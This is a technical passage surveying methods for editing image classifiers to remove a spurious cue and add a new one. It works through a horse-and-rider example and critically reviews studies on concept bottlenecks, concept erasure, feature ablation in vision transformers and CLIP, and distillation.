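Let V be a grid with one concept vector in each column. The effects of all the concepts on the class score are then Vᵀw. Let e be the list of effects the editor wants. A real layer has far more features than the editor has concepts, so many sets of weights would produce e, and a sensible choice is the one closest to the old weights. If Δ is the change in the weights, the problem is to

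minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to VᵀΔ = e − Vᵀw

Any part of Δ perpendicular to every concept vector would make the change larger without altering the effects. The smallest Δ is therefore a combination of the concept vectors, Δ = Va for some list of numbers a. Substituting this into the requirement gives VᵀVa = e − Vᵀw, and solving for a gives the rule:

w' = w + V(VᵀV)⁻¹(e − Vᵀw)

The grid VᵀV holds the dot products between the concept vectors. If the vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular, it is the identity matrix, and the rule reduces to the obvious method. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, let t₁ and t₂ be the required changes in the effects of the rider and the bridle. The editor adds these multiples of the two vectors:

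rider: (t₁ − c t₂) / (1 − c²)

bridle: (t₂ − c t₁) / (1 − c²)

In the example, t₁ is −2, t₂ is 0.8 and c is 0.6, so the multiples are −3.875 and 3.125. Adding them to (2, 0, 1) gives (0, 2.5, 1) again.

The closer the cosine c is to 1, the larger the change has to be, and when c is 1 the swap is impossible. With a cosine of 0.95, the second weight would have to be 6.4 instead of 2.5. The larger weight would magnify any error in the measured bridle vector and the effect of anything else that uses the second feature.

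The rule preserves the effects of only those concepts the editor lists. To keep the effect of a mane or a saddle unchanged, the editor adds that concept's vector to V and specifies zero change for it.

### Why the two-part layer edit gives the same weights

The full two-part layer edit sends the bridle to the rider's old output and the rider to zero. With the body left alone, its grid is [[0, 1.25, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1]]. If the edited layer feeds straight into the head, the head's weights of (2, 0, 1) turn this into

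2 × (0, 1.25, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 2.5, 1)

This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Let the columns of T be the outputs that the editor wants for the concepts in V. If the layer originally passes its input through unchanged and C is the identity, the layer edit is

W' = I + (T − V)(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The horse score becomes w · W'g(x), which is the same as applying the weights W'ᵀw to the original features:

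W'ᵀw = w + V(VᵀV)⁻¹(Tᵀw − Vᵀw)

Tᵀw lists the points that the head gives to the target outputs, here 0, 2 and 1. These are the effects in e, so the formula is the general rule for the weights.

If the editor computes C from ordinary pictures, the two methods still agree, provided that the weight edit minimises the total squared change in the horse score on those pictures, rather than the change in the weights:

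w' = w + C⁻¹V(VᵀC⁻¹V)⁻¹(e − Vᵀw)

The match applies only to the horse score, and it fails if the network does anything nonlinear between the edited layer and the head, such as setting negative numbers to zero.

### Deleting a concept and retraining the rest

Calculating new weights can't stop a removed cue from affecting the classifier again through a concept nobody listed. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) measured this problem. Six people marked the concepts they considered spurious, and the researchers deleted those concepts and retrained the models. The table shows the accuracy of post-hoc bottlenecks, in per cent, on the worst-classified group, such as waterbirds photographed over land.

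| Treatment | Waterbirds and landbirds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deletion and corrected retraining | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Ordinary retraining uses the same biased photographs, so the model can learn to rely on the old cue again through a different concept. In one model, "forest" and "tree" were among the top five concepts for landbirds. After both were deleted and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" appeared in the top five.

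The corrected method, CBDebug, changes how much each photograph counts in training. It first records the scores of the deleted concepts for every training photograph. It then makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the concepts and the classes. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and each photograph gets the weight

u = p / (1 − p)

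where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the record comes from the shuffled set. A waterbird over water is typical of the real data, so its p might be 0.3 and its weight 0.43. A waterbird over land is rare there, and a p of 0.8 would give it a weight of 4. The method also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some photographs, mostly those with low weights, and keeps their labels. A waterbird over water might get some bamboo.

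Reweighting without the blended pictures did slightly better on the birds, at 55.6%, but both bird results varied by about 16 points between sessions, so the difference means little. Overall accuracy can also fall. On photographs of celebrities' faces, where a language model chose the concepts to delete, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3% while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

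For the horse rule, this method would make photographs of riderless horses count for more. It deletes a concept, but what replaces it depends on training. The replacement might be the bridle, but it could just as well be the mane or a stable door.

### Estimating what retraining would do

Two related studies replace retraining, which takes time, with a calculation. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended it. Both use influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if the training data changed.

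Training looks for parameters θ at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so that no small change reduces the error further. Deleting a concept gives a new loss, L', whose gradient is zero at some other parameters θ'. If the gradient changes roughly in a straight line between the two, then

0 = ∇L'(θ') ≈ ∇L'(θ) + H(θ' − θ)

and therefore

θ' ≈ θ − H⁻¹∇L'(θ)

Here ∇L' is the gradient of the new loss, and the Hessian H describes how that gradient changes with each parameter. The method applies this step first to the part of the network that scores concepts, then to the layer that computes class scores from the concept scores. The formula needs the same number of parameters before and after, so the researchers set the deleted concept's score to zero instead of removing it. The result is the same because a zero input adds nothing in a linear layer. They also approximate H to make inverting it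 faster and more stable.

In the 2026 study, Lin and colleagues deleted ten of 112 concepts at random from a bird classifier. The calculation took about half a minute and gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.779. Retraining took 87 minutes and gave 0.781. For a classifier of knee X-rays, the calculation took just over two minutes and gave 0.841, while retraining took more than four hours and gave 0.845. They also made ten small corrections in a row, each starting from the previous estimate, and the gap between the estimates and retraining didn't grow.

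These tests show that the estimate comes close to retraining, but they don't show that a cue has gone. The researchers chose the deleted concepts at random, not because they were misleading. If ordinary retraining on biased photographs replaces "forest" with "bamboo", an accurate estimate of it should too.

Hu and colleagues state that their method extends directly to adding a concept, as do their successors, but both groups work out and test only deletion. Adding a bridle concept would require bridle labels for the training photographs, since these bottlenecks learn their concepts from labels. The 2026 version can also be updated with new photographs without full retraining. An editor could use this to add pictures of led horses, but training would still determine how much weight the bridle gets.

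### Class weights that come from words

If a bottleneck has enough concepts, its final layer can classify well even when the concept scores are random mixtures of the features. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the column labelled "bridle" has anything to do with bridles. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, respond to this problem by dropping the final layer. Their model, built on CLIP, computes one list of concept scores from the image and another from the name of the class. It sets negative scores to zero and compares the two lists:

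class score = k × (sum of the n largest products IᵢTᵢ) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

I is the image's list, T is the class's list and k is a constant. In most of the tests, n is 5. T serves the same purpose as the row of weights in the other bottlenecks, but it comes from text.

An editor can still change T by hand. The classifier labelled one photograph "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no such sign. Setting that concept's score for the class to zero corrected the prediction. Another concept, "a customer", counted more towards "barbershop" than towards "barber chair". Making the two scores equal corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and made two others wrong. These edits delete or adjust a concept that the class already uses. Only the five largest products count, so deleting one of them also brings in the sixth.

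In a larger experiment, the researchers instead changed the scores of each test photograph, adding a fixed amount to the score of every concept that its labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on a collection of 200 bird species. Adding four times that amount lowered accuracy to 77.3% on ImageNet and 71.7% on the bird collection.

As a control, they shuffled the links between the labels and the concept scores, keeping the number of positive labels per photograph the same. The smaller amount then gave 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds. The gain therefore depended on raising the scores of the right concepts.

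The control is less conclusive about whether the scores match their names. The labels come from an object detector, and for the training photographs the researchers used it to check only for concepts associated with the correct class. If they labelled the test photographs the same way, the labels contained information about the correct class, and shuffling removed that information too. Such information seems to matter, because ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5% when the researchers deleted the scores of every concept they hadn't used the detector to check for.

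This experiment doesn't install a new cue either, because raising scores in individual photographs doesn't change the rule for any class. Shi and colleagues could have installed one by raising the bridle's score in the list for "horse", but they report no such edit.

Their image searches suggest rewording the class as another way to do this. For the query "Give me a crane", the strongest text concepts included "heavy equipment" and "forklift". When the query specified the animal, "wildlife" and "wild animals" appeared near the top instead, and the search found the bird. An editor might similarly replace "horse" with "a horse wearing a bridle", though this gives no direct control over how much weight the bridle gets or what else changes. An image's concept scores can also be odd, as with the bird image, for which "lobster" was the second strongest concept.

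## Removing the old cue inside the network

Setting the rider's weight to zero in the horse score leaves the rider in the features, where other classes can still use it. An editor can instead remove the rider from the features partway through the network, so that later layers compute their outputs without it. This needs no table of concepts, and it can remove the cue before later layers mix it with others. But it also prevents every other class from using the rider, and it may remove part of the bridle too.

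### Projecting out the rider

Let h be a layer's features and c the rider's concept vector, scaled to length 1. The usual way to remove the rider is a projection:

h' = h − (h · c)c

The dot product measures how far the features extend in the rider direction, and the formula subtracts that much. With the invented vectors from the earlier sections, c is (1, 0, 0) and a ridden horse with a bridle has the features (1.6, 0.8, 1). The projection turns these into (0, 0.8, 1). A led horse with a bridle starts at (0.6, 0.8, 1) and also ends at (0, 0.8, 1), so later layers receive the same input whether or not the horse has a rider.

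Methods differ in how they choose c. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes one that uses the difference of means. Another method trains a probe, projects out the probe's weights, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe can detect the concept. Each round removes another direction and any other information the network stores there.

### When projection is the same as editing the weights

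If the projected features go straight into a linear head, a class with weights w gets the score

w · h' = w · h − (h · c)(w · c) = (w − (w · c)c) · h

plus its usual constant. The right-hand side is an ordinary class score with new weights. With the horse weights (2, 0, 1) from the previous section, the new weights are (0, 0, 1). The rider's contribution falls from 2 points to 0, and the bridle's from 1.2 to 0. Giving the second feature a weight of 2.5 then completes the swap, with the same weights as the general rule.

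Unlike an edit to the horse weights alone, the projection changes the weights of every class in this way, including "bicycle".

The equivalence breaks down earlier in the network, because later layers do more than add up weighted features. Suppose that a later layer passes only one number to the head:

u = max(0, rider feature + body feature − 0.5)

Ignoring bridles, the table shows u with and without a projection before this layer.

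| Photograph | u without projection | u with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ridden horse | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Loose horse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rider on a bicycle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither horse nor rider | 0 | 0 |

Changing the head's weights cannot reproduce the last column. Without the projection, the head receives 0.5 for both the loose horse and the cyclist, so it would give them the same score whatever its weights. The projection separates them because it acts before the two features merge.

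An editor can still build an early projection into the weights of the next layer. If that layer multiplies its input by W, the new weights are W − Wccᵀ, a rank-one edit like those that remap concepts. In a residual network, the skip connection also carries the unprojected features, so the editor would have to change every layer that takes them as input.

The later layers may also recover the rider. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear removal methods guarantee removal only against linear readers, and only on the data used to fit the methods. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can recover a concept after a projection. A linear head can't do this, but several nonlinear layers might. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that a concept linear probes can hardly detect across all examples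 may still be easy to detect within a single class. An editor should therefore check for traces of the rider among horse photographs alone, as well as in the whole collection.

### What the projection takes with it

Projecting out the rider vector can also shorten the bridle vector, by an amount that depends on the cosine between them. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give the rule that projecting out one of two vectors with cosine ρ leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. At a cosine of 0.6, the bridle vector keeps 64% of its squared length, or 80% of its length. At 0.95 it keeps about 31% of its length, and at 1 or −1 it disappears.

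A different linear map can remove the rider and leave the bridle exactly as it was. For the invented vectors, one such map is

[[0, 0.75, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

The map sends the rider to zero. It returns (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the bridle because it rebuilds the bridle's first feature from its second. This also enlarges anything else that uses the second feature by a factor of 1.25. Samanta and colleagues prove that every map of this kind must stretch some input by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when the cosine ρ is 0.6 and 3.2 when it is 0.95. The closer the two concepts are, the more the map amplifies errors and unrelated features.

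They measured the damage in very small networks that compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct them. In 30 of these networks, they made two inputs, A and B, use opposite directions, which is the worst case. They scored detection of B by the AUC, the chance that a random example with B gets a higher output than a random example without it. Projecting out B's direction lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. It also raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046.

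Training only the part of the network that outputs B suppressed B just as well without harming A, but B remained in the compressed features. In a larger group of 100 such networks, restoring just one number, the constant added to B's output, raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.815. Removing the rider by editing class weights involves the same trade-off. It leaves the bridle's features intact, but it also leaves the rider's, so later fine-tuning on ridden horses could bring the cue back.

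Some of the damage is avoidable because it comes from a badly measured vector. Erogullari and colleagues tested this with the penalty that pushes concept vectors to be perpendicular. They stamped a date on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that the network learned to use the date. They also added a white box to 50% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the rest. Projecting out the ordinary "timestamp" vector helped only slightly on stamped test photographs and clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. When they instead projected out the vector found with the penalty, the network did well on both.

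### Suppressing the cue only when a condition is met

Even an accurate vector can cause problems if one class should ignore a concept that another class needs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump. If the classifier stores "hurdle" close to "stripes", suppressing the hurdle direction also weakens stripes, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses. The paper's measurements come from computer-generated birds and photographs of skin lesions, not from this example.

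They start from a version of the projection that moves each picture to an ordinary value instead of to zero:

h' = h − ((h − m) · c)c

Here m is the average of the features over pictures without the cue. Just before a linear head, using m instead of the plain projection only shifts each class score by a constant. The difference matters more earlier in the network, because a nonlinear layer may produce poor outputs for values it rarely receives.

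The formula assumes that pictures without the cue hardly vary in the direction c, but measurements showed that they do. In one experiment, the researchers put a green box into a third of the training pictures of one kind of bird and labelled those pictures as a second kind. The network learned to give the second label whenever the box was present. But ordinary pictures of the second kind also had high values in the box's direction, so removing that direction pushed them towards the first label. In a ResNet18, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%.

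Their remedy is to suppress the cue only when a condition holds. The network first processes the picture normally. If it predicts a class known to rely on the cue, or if a separate detector finds the cue, the later layers run again on the projected features. Otherwise, the first prediction is kept. With the detector as the condition, the ResNet18 was right on 97.6% of clean pictures and 97.0% of pictures with a box, up from 12.1% of pictures with a box before any correction. The other two networks in that experiment kept their accuracy on clean pictures but still failed on pictures with a box.

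For skin lesions, the unwanted cues were plasters, pen marks and light reflections. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean photographs and on a test set where every photograph has an added reflection.

| When the cue is suppressed | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
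| Never | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Related class predicted | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| Cue detected | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

The conditions prevented most of the harm to clean photographs. The benefit on photographs with a reflection was less consistent. Constant suppression worked best for the VGG16, probably because the detector missed many reflections and left those photographs uncorrected. The class condition did better than the detector in all three networks, but with it the EfficientNet lost nearly seven points on clean photographs.

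Later theory supports making the removal depend on the picture. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of how to make networks forget whole classes, proves that if the directions to delete overlap with those that the remaining classes use, no fixed linear map can delete them without some harm to those classes. A conditional map can reduce the harm, which then depends on how often the map is triggered by pictures that should have been left alone. The map that spares the bridle is also subject to this limit, because "bicycle" uses the rider itself, which any fixed removal would delete.

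For the horse rule, the natural condition is that the network has predicted "horse". A ridden camel mislabelled as a horse would then lose the rider's points, while a cyclist would keep them. But the condition does little to protect the bridle, because most bridles appear in photographs of ridden horses, which the projection would change. In the invented example, a bridle would reach the later layers as (0, 0.8, 0) on a ridden horse and as (0.6, 0.8, 0) on a led horse, and those layers might treat the two differently. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still damage valid concepts in the pictures it corrects.

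### Switching off one feature in a vision transformer

These projections need a concept vector built from examples. Newer methods break a layer's output into thousands of candidate features and let a person pick out the unwanted one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features. The researchers trained one for each layer. Working backward from the class score, they then estimated which features in each layer contribute most to that score through the features already selected in the layer above.

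For a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, this produced a small diagram in which a "freight car" feature near the end of the network drew on three features in the layer below, representing graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers repeated the analysis on one picture from each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, and switched off the spurious feature they found in each.

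The evaluation compared pictures that contain the real object with pictures that contain only the spurious cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. The AUC is the chance that the picture with the real object gets the higher class score. Switching off the feature raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904, which means that pictures with only the cue outranked real objects in about 10% of pairs, down from about 15%. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole went from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training pictures of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

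One picture per class therefore gave most of the available improvement, but two thirds of the wrong rankings remained. Other features may also carry information about graffiti, or the network may confuse the pictures for reasons unrelated to the cue.

The same test would suit the horse rule, with photographs of riders on camels or bicycles as the pictures that contain only the cue. It would show whether the classifier still labels these pictures "horse". Checking whether it now recognises horses without riders would need a separate test.

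### Setting singular values to zero in CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, find the parts to remove by reading the network's weights. They work on CLIP's image network, a vision transformer whose layers contain attention heads. Each head copies information between patches of the image, and a grid of weights determines which information it copies. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this grid into simple parts:

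output = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the information arriving from a patch. Each part of the head reads one direction, uᵢ, and writes another, vᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ sets its strength. Setting σᵢ to zero switches off that part and leaves the others unchanged.

The last four layers of the network they studied have 4,096 such parts. The researchers described each one with five phrases whose CLIP text vectors together come close to vᵢ. One part, for example, got "ocean beach", "surf culture" and three phrases about places in California. The language model GPT-5-mini then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each set of phrases related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set the singular value of every part rated 3 or higher to zero.

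They tested the edit on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on both water and land backgrounds. CLIP classified the pictures by comparing them with the class names, without training on the collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent, overall and for the worst-classified group.

| Edit | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random parts removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
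| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background parts removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random edit shows that the gain came from the choice of parts. But removing whole heads, a cruder method from earlier work, achieved most of that gain, and the finer edit added only 2.6 points for the worst group.

Two other studies of a smaller CLIP model report similar improvements. Chen and colleagues, whose transcoder search also found the graffiti cue, collected one set of features for water and one for land. They assumed that features in both sets described the birds, and held the others at their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose by 23 points from 48%. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) instead removed background concepts from CLIP's final output and reports a gain of 22.6% for the worst group. The studies used different classifiers, so the figures aren't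 strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that editing deep inside the network works better than editing its output.

Gentile and colleagues' edit stops one head from writing a direction, but other heads and layers can still write it, whereas a projection removes the direction whatever its source.

The method's success also depends on the concept. Using it to suppress violent, sexual and other unsafe content barely raised the share of unsafe text queries for which CLIP ranked the matching safe image in its top ten results, from 29.3% to 29.5%. Backgrounds are easy to target because no bird class depends on them. A part described as "horse rider" would be harder to judge, since the "bicycle" class might use it too.

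Singular values can also be raised, which might help add the new concept. Gentile and colleagues strengthened the parts related to a task and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point for flowers, 0.8 for textures and 0.3 for aircraft. These gains were much smaller than those from removing backgrounds.

### Correcting the features of a single image

An editor can also replace a concept in the features of one photograph. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a person tell an ordinary network which concepts a picture contains. They first train a probe q on a small set of pictures with concept labels. Given the person's concept values t, they look for new features h' that minimise

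λ × (disagreement between q(h') and t) + (distance between h' and h)

The first term makes the features match the person's concept values, and the second keeps them close to the original features. A larger λ gives the person's values more influence. The later layers then compute a new label from h'. In one example, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes the label to "grizzly bear".

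This corrects one prediction and leaves the rule as it was. For the horse classifier, an accurate report wouldn't correct the prediction either. Suppose a person reports a bridle and no rider in an unlabelled photograph of a led horse. In the original invented formula, a bridle has no effect on the horse score, so the score stays at 2, below the threshold of 3.5. To get the label "horse", the person would have to falsely report a rider.

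The experiments show the same dependence on what the network already uses. Supplying correct concept values improved ordinary networks' predictions on animal photographs but not on chest X-rays. The researchers suggest that the X-ray networks may not rely strongly on the concepts that doctors had recorded. They then fine-tuned the layers after h' to predict the right label from the corrected features. The X-ray networks then responded to corrections, and their AUC without corrections also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808. Fine-tuning changes the rule, but it doesn't let a person specify how much each concept should count.

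### Swapping objects by subtraction and addition

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, replaced objects in the final features of CLIP and another image network with simple arithmetic. They used computer-generated scenes of two solids, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. The vector for an object was the average of the features over all scenes that contained it. To replace the red cube with a green one, they computed

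new features = old features − k × (red cube vector) + k × (green cube vector)

with k usually equal to 1. They counted an edit as successful if, among all 576 scenes, the one with the most similar features was the intended one.

In the smaller of two CLIP models, every edit succeeded when the two objects in the original scene had different colours and shapes, but only 38% succeeded when the objects shared a colour or shape, as a red cube and a red sphere do. In the larger model, the success rate fell from 98% to 10%. Linear probes still recognised the objects in most of the edited features, so the edits had not destroyed the scene, but the edited features no longer matched a real picture of it.

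Overlap alone doesn't explain this. If features add up, subtracting the rider from (1.6, 0.8, 1) leaves (0.6, 0.8, 1), which is a bridled horse without a rider. Subtraction removes less than projection here, because it takes away only the rider's share of the first feature. The problem arises when the effects of two things on the same feature don't add up. If a rider and a bridle together raise the first feature to 1.2 instead of 1.6, subtracting the full rider vector leaves 0.2, a third of what a bridle normally produces.

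Uselis and colleagues also attribute the failures to interference between the shared properties. They found that a smaller k often worked better when the objects had something in common, as one would expect from interference. In the example, subtracting 0.6 of the rider vector leaves the bridle's usual 0.6. An editor would therefore have to choose the strength using photographs that show a rider and a bridle together, and check it on photographs that show only one of them. Subtraction also requires a rider detector, because subtracting the rider vector when the photograph shows a riderless horse would give the first feature a value that no ordinary photograph produces.

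## Editing a readable copy and training the network to follow it

An editor can also build a small, readable model that imitates the network on a few classes, replace a concept in that model, and then train the network to reproduce the edited model's outputs. This last step is called distillation, with the edited model as the teacher and the network as the student.

The editor could use the readable model itself, but it is usually less accurate. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Xiong and colleagues measured 62.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and 54.5% for a concept bottleneck built on it. Distilling is meant to transfer the edit without that loss.

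### A graph of concepts for each class

The method that He and colleagues published in January 2024 starts by cutting photographs of a class into patches of several sizes. The network computes features for each patch, and a clustering program groups patches with similar features. One cluster might contain pieces of deck and another pieces of sea. The method treats each cluster as a visual concept and represents it by the average of its patches' features. Nobody has to collect example pictures of each concept, but a person has to look at the patches to see what a cluster shows.

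The most important concepts, for example four per class, become the nodes of a graph. To build the graph for a photograph, the method looks for patches whose features are close to each concept's average. Links join every pair of nodes in both directions. Each link records where the two patches are in the picture and has a trainable number for how strongly one concept depends on the other.

A graph network then computes the class scores from these graphs. It is trained to match the original network's outputs on the same photographs.

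Some evidence suggests that such a copy identifies what the original network relies on. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced an earlier version of the graph network in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* and tested it on 119 photographs that a classifier had got wrong. In each photograph, they used the copy to find the patch that counted against the correct class, then replaced it with a better example of the same concept from another photograph. Five photographs remained misclassified. Pasting in random patches left 117 wrong, and replacing patches that already counted in favour of the correct class left 115 wrong. The experiment edited only the photographs and did not change the classifier.

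### Swapping a node and distilling with two teachers

In the 2024 method, the editor can add or delete links, or replace a node with another concept from the pool of clusters. A bridle is in the pool only if the network's features group bridle patches together. He et al. also recommend cutting patches only from the regions that most affect the class score, to exclude backgrounds. This filter may discard the bridle if it has no effect on the horse score.

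The editor then redraws the graphs of all the training photographs to fit the edited version and trains a new graph network on them. This network learns from the true labels, not from the original network's outputs, so the editor doesn't set how much each concept counts.

Distillation combines two teachers. The graph network covers the edited classes, and a frozen copy of the original network covers the rest:

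target for an edited class = graph network's probability × total probability that the original gives to the edited classes

target for any other class = original network's probability

Suppose the edited classes are "horse" and "cow". For a photograph of a horse being led, the original network gives probabilities of 0.2 for "horse", 0.6 for "cow" and 0.2 for all other classes combined. If the edited graph network gives 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow", the targets are 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2. The student starts with the original network's weights and trains on a mixture of these targets and the true labels.

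The graph network can only move probability between the edited classes. If "horse" were the only edited class, the graph network would always give it a probability of 1, and the targets would equal the original network's outputs. An editor therefore has to also include the classes that the original network confuses with riderless horses.

### The aircraft-carrier test

He and colleagues tried the method on their VGG16 classifier, which sorts photographs of ships, tanks and aircraft into 30 classes. Each class had 70 training and 70 test photographs. The network often confused three similar aircraft carriers, so they edited the graphs for those classes. The table shows the edits and the accuracy in per cent.

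| Carrier | Concept replaced | Links changed | Original network | Distilled, graphs unedited | Distilled, graphs edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | Background, by the ship's island | One removed | 69 | 69 | 74 |
| Type 002 | None | One removed, a two-way link added | 71 | 70 | 76 |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | Deck edge, by the hull number | None | 59 | 58 | 66 |

Average accuracy on the other 27 classes was 89.3% before distillation and 89.7% afterwards.

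The run with unedited graphs is a good control. It went through the same training and distillation, and accuracy hardly changed, so the gain in the last column must come from the edits. But this doesn't show that the replaced concepts were responsible. Type 002 gained five points from changes to its links alone, as many as Type 001 gained with a new concept. The three classes compete for the same photographs, so the changes to the other two may also have helped Type 002. For the same reason, the Admiral Kuznetsov's seven-point gain may not come entirely from its replaced concept. Separate runs for each edit would have distinguished these effects, and a run with random edits would have shown whether the choice of edit mattered.

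The gains are also small in absolute terms, about 12 more correct answers on 210 photographs. The accuracy figures don't show how many photographs the student corrected and how many it newly got wrong. Twelve corrections with no new errors would be convincing, but chance could easily explain the difference if there were 40 corrections and 28 new errors.

He and colleagues report only accuracy, which does not show that the network now recognises the Type 001 by its island. They could have checked this with a counterfactual test, covering the island in some test photographs and repainting the background in others.

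### Deleting phrases from a linear copy

The 2025 method of Xiong and colleagues, CBM-HNMU, uses a simpler copy and chooses the concepts automatically. The language model GPT-3.5 first writes a list of descriptive phrases for a dataset, such as "oval petals". A program called CRAFT then picks out regions of each photograph that correspond to recurring patterns in the network's features. CLIP compares every region with every phrase, and a phrase's concept score is the average over the regions:

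concept score = average of (CLIP's vector for a region · CLIP's vector for the phrase)

The copy uses a linear layer to turn concept scores into class scores, and is trained to match the original network's scores for a group of classes that the network often confuses. When the copy covered fewer than a quarter of the classes, how accurately it imitated the network and the eventual gain were both fairly stable, but both became much worse when it covered all of them.

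The method looks for two kinds of harmful phrase, those that lower the score of the correct class and those that raise the score of a class the copy wrongly predicts. It measures a phrase's contribution by multiplying its concept score, its weight and the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. For a linear copy, this is proportional to

weight × (concept score)²

The method adds up the contributions over validation photographs, then sets the affected class's weights for the most harmful phrases of each kind to zero.

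This procedure could easily overlook the rider, because it finds concepts whose presence causes errors, and the errors on riderless horses come from the rider's absence. In those photographs, the rider's concept score is low, so it contributes little. When a rider is present, it raises the score of the correct class, so the procedure treats it as helpful. The procedure would flag the rider only if the validation photographs included something like ridden camels that the copy labels "horse". A person editing a graph can remove the rider whether or not the validation set includes such photographs.

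The distillation step again combines the edited copy's outputs for the confused classes with the original network's outputs for the others. The student starts as the original network and trains for ten passes through the validation photographs. Unlike the graph method, this step doesn't use the true labels.

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset that Xiong and colleagues tested. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 80.92% to 83.56%, while 14 of the 24 gains were below one percentage point.

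### How much of the gain comes from the chosen concepts

To test their selection method, Xiong and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen concepts and distilled the result in the same way. On Flower-102, a collection of flower photographs, the unedited NFResNet50 network scored 94.28%. It reached 95.36% with the selected concepts deleted and 94.72% with random ones deleted. Random deletion therefore helped too, although they present its result as poor. The table gives the gain over the unedited network in percentage points.

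| Network | Pictures | Selected concepts deleted | Random concepts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50 | Flowers | 1.08 | 0.44 |
| NFResNet50 | Birds | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| NFResNet50 | Aircraft | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| ViT-Small | Flowers | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ViT-Small | Birds | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ViT-Small | Aircraft | 1.06 | 0.09 |

Deleting the selected concepts gained 0.72 points on average, and deleting random ones gained 0.30, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on which concepts the researchers deleted. The comparison may also favour the selected concepts, because the researchers chose the number of deletions that worked best over several experiments and used the same settings for the random runs. They didn't run this control on CIFAR-10, where the gain was largest.

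Other figures also suggest that distillation itself helps. Across three networks on Flower-102, the procedure corrected the predictions for 144 test photographs, but 52 of these photographs neither belonged to an edited class nor had been mistaken for one. Deleting concepts raised the accuracy of NFResNet50's readable copy on the flowers by only 0.12 points, about a ninth of what the network itself gained. Distillation may help because the student trains on validation photographs that the original network had not trained on. Distilling the copy back without deleting anything, as He and colleagues did, would have measured the effect of distillation alone.

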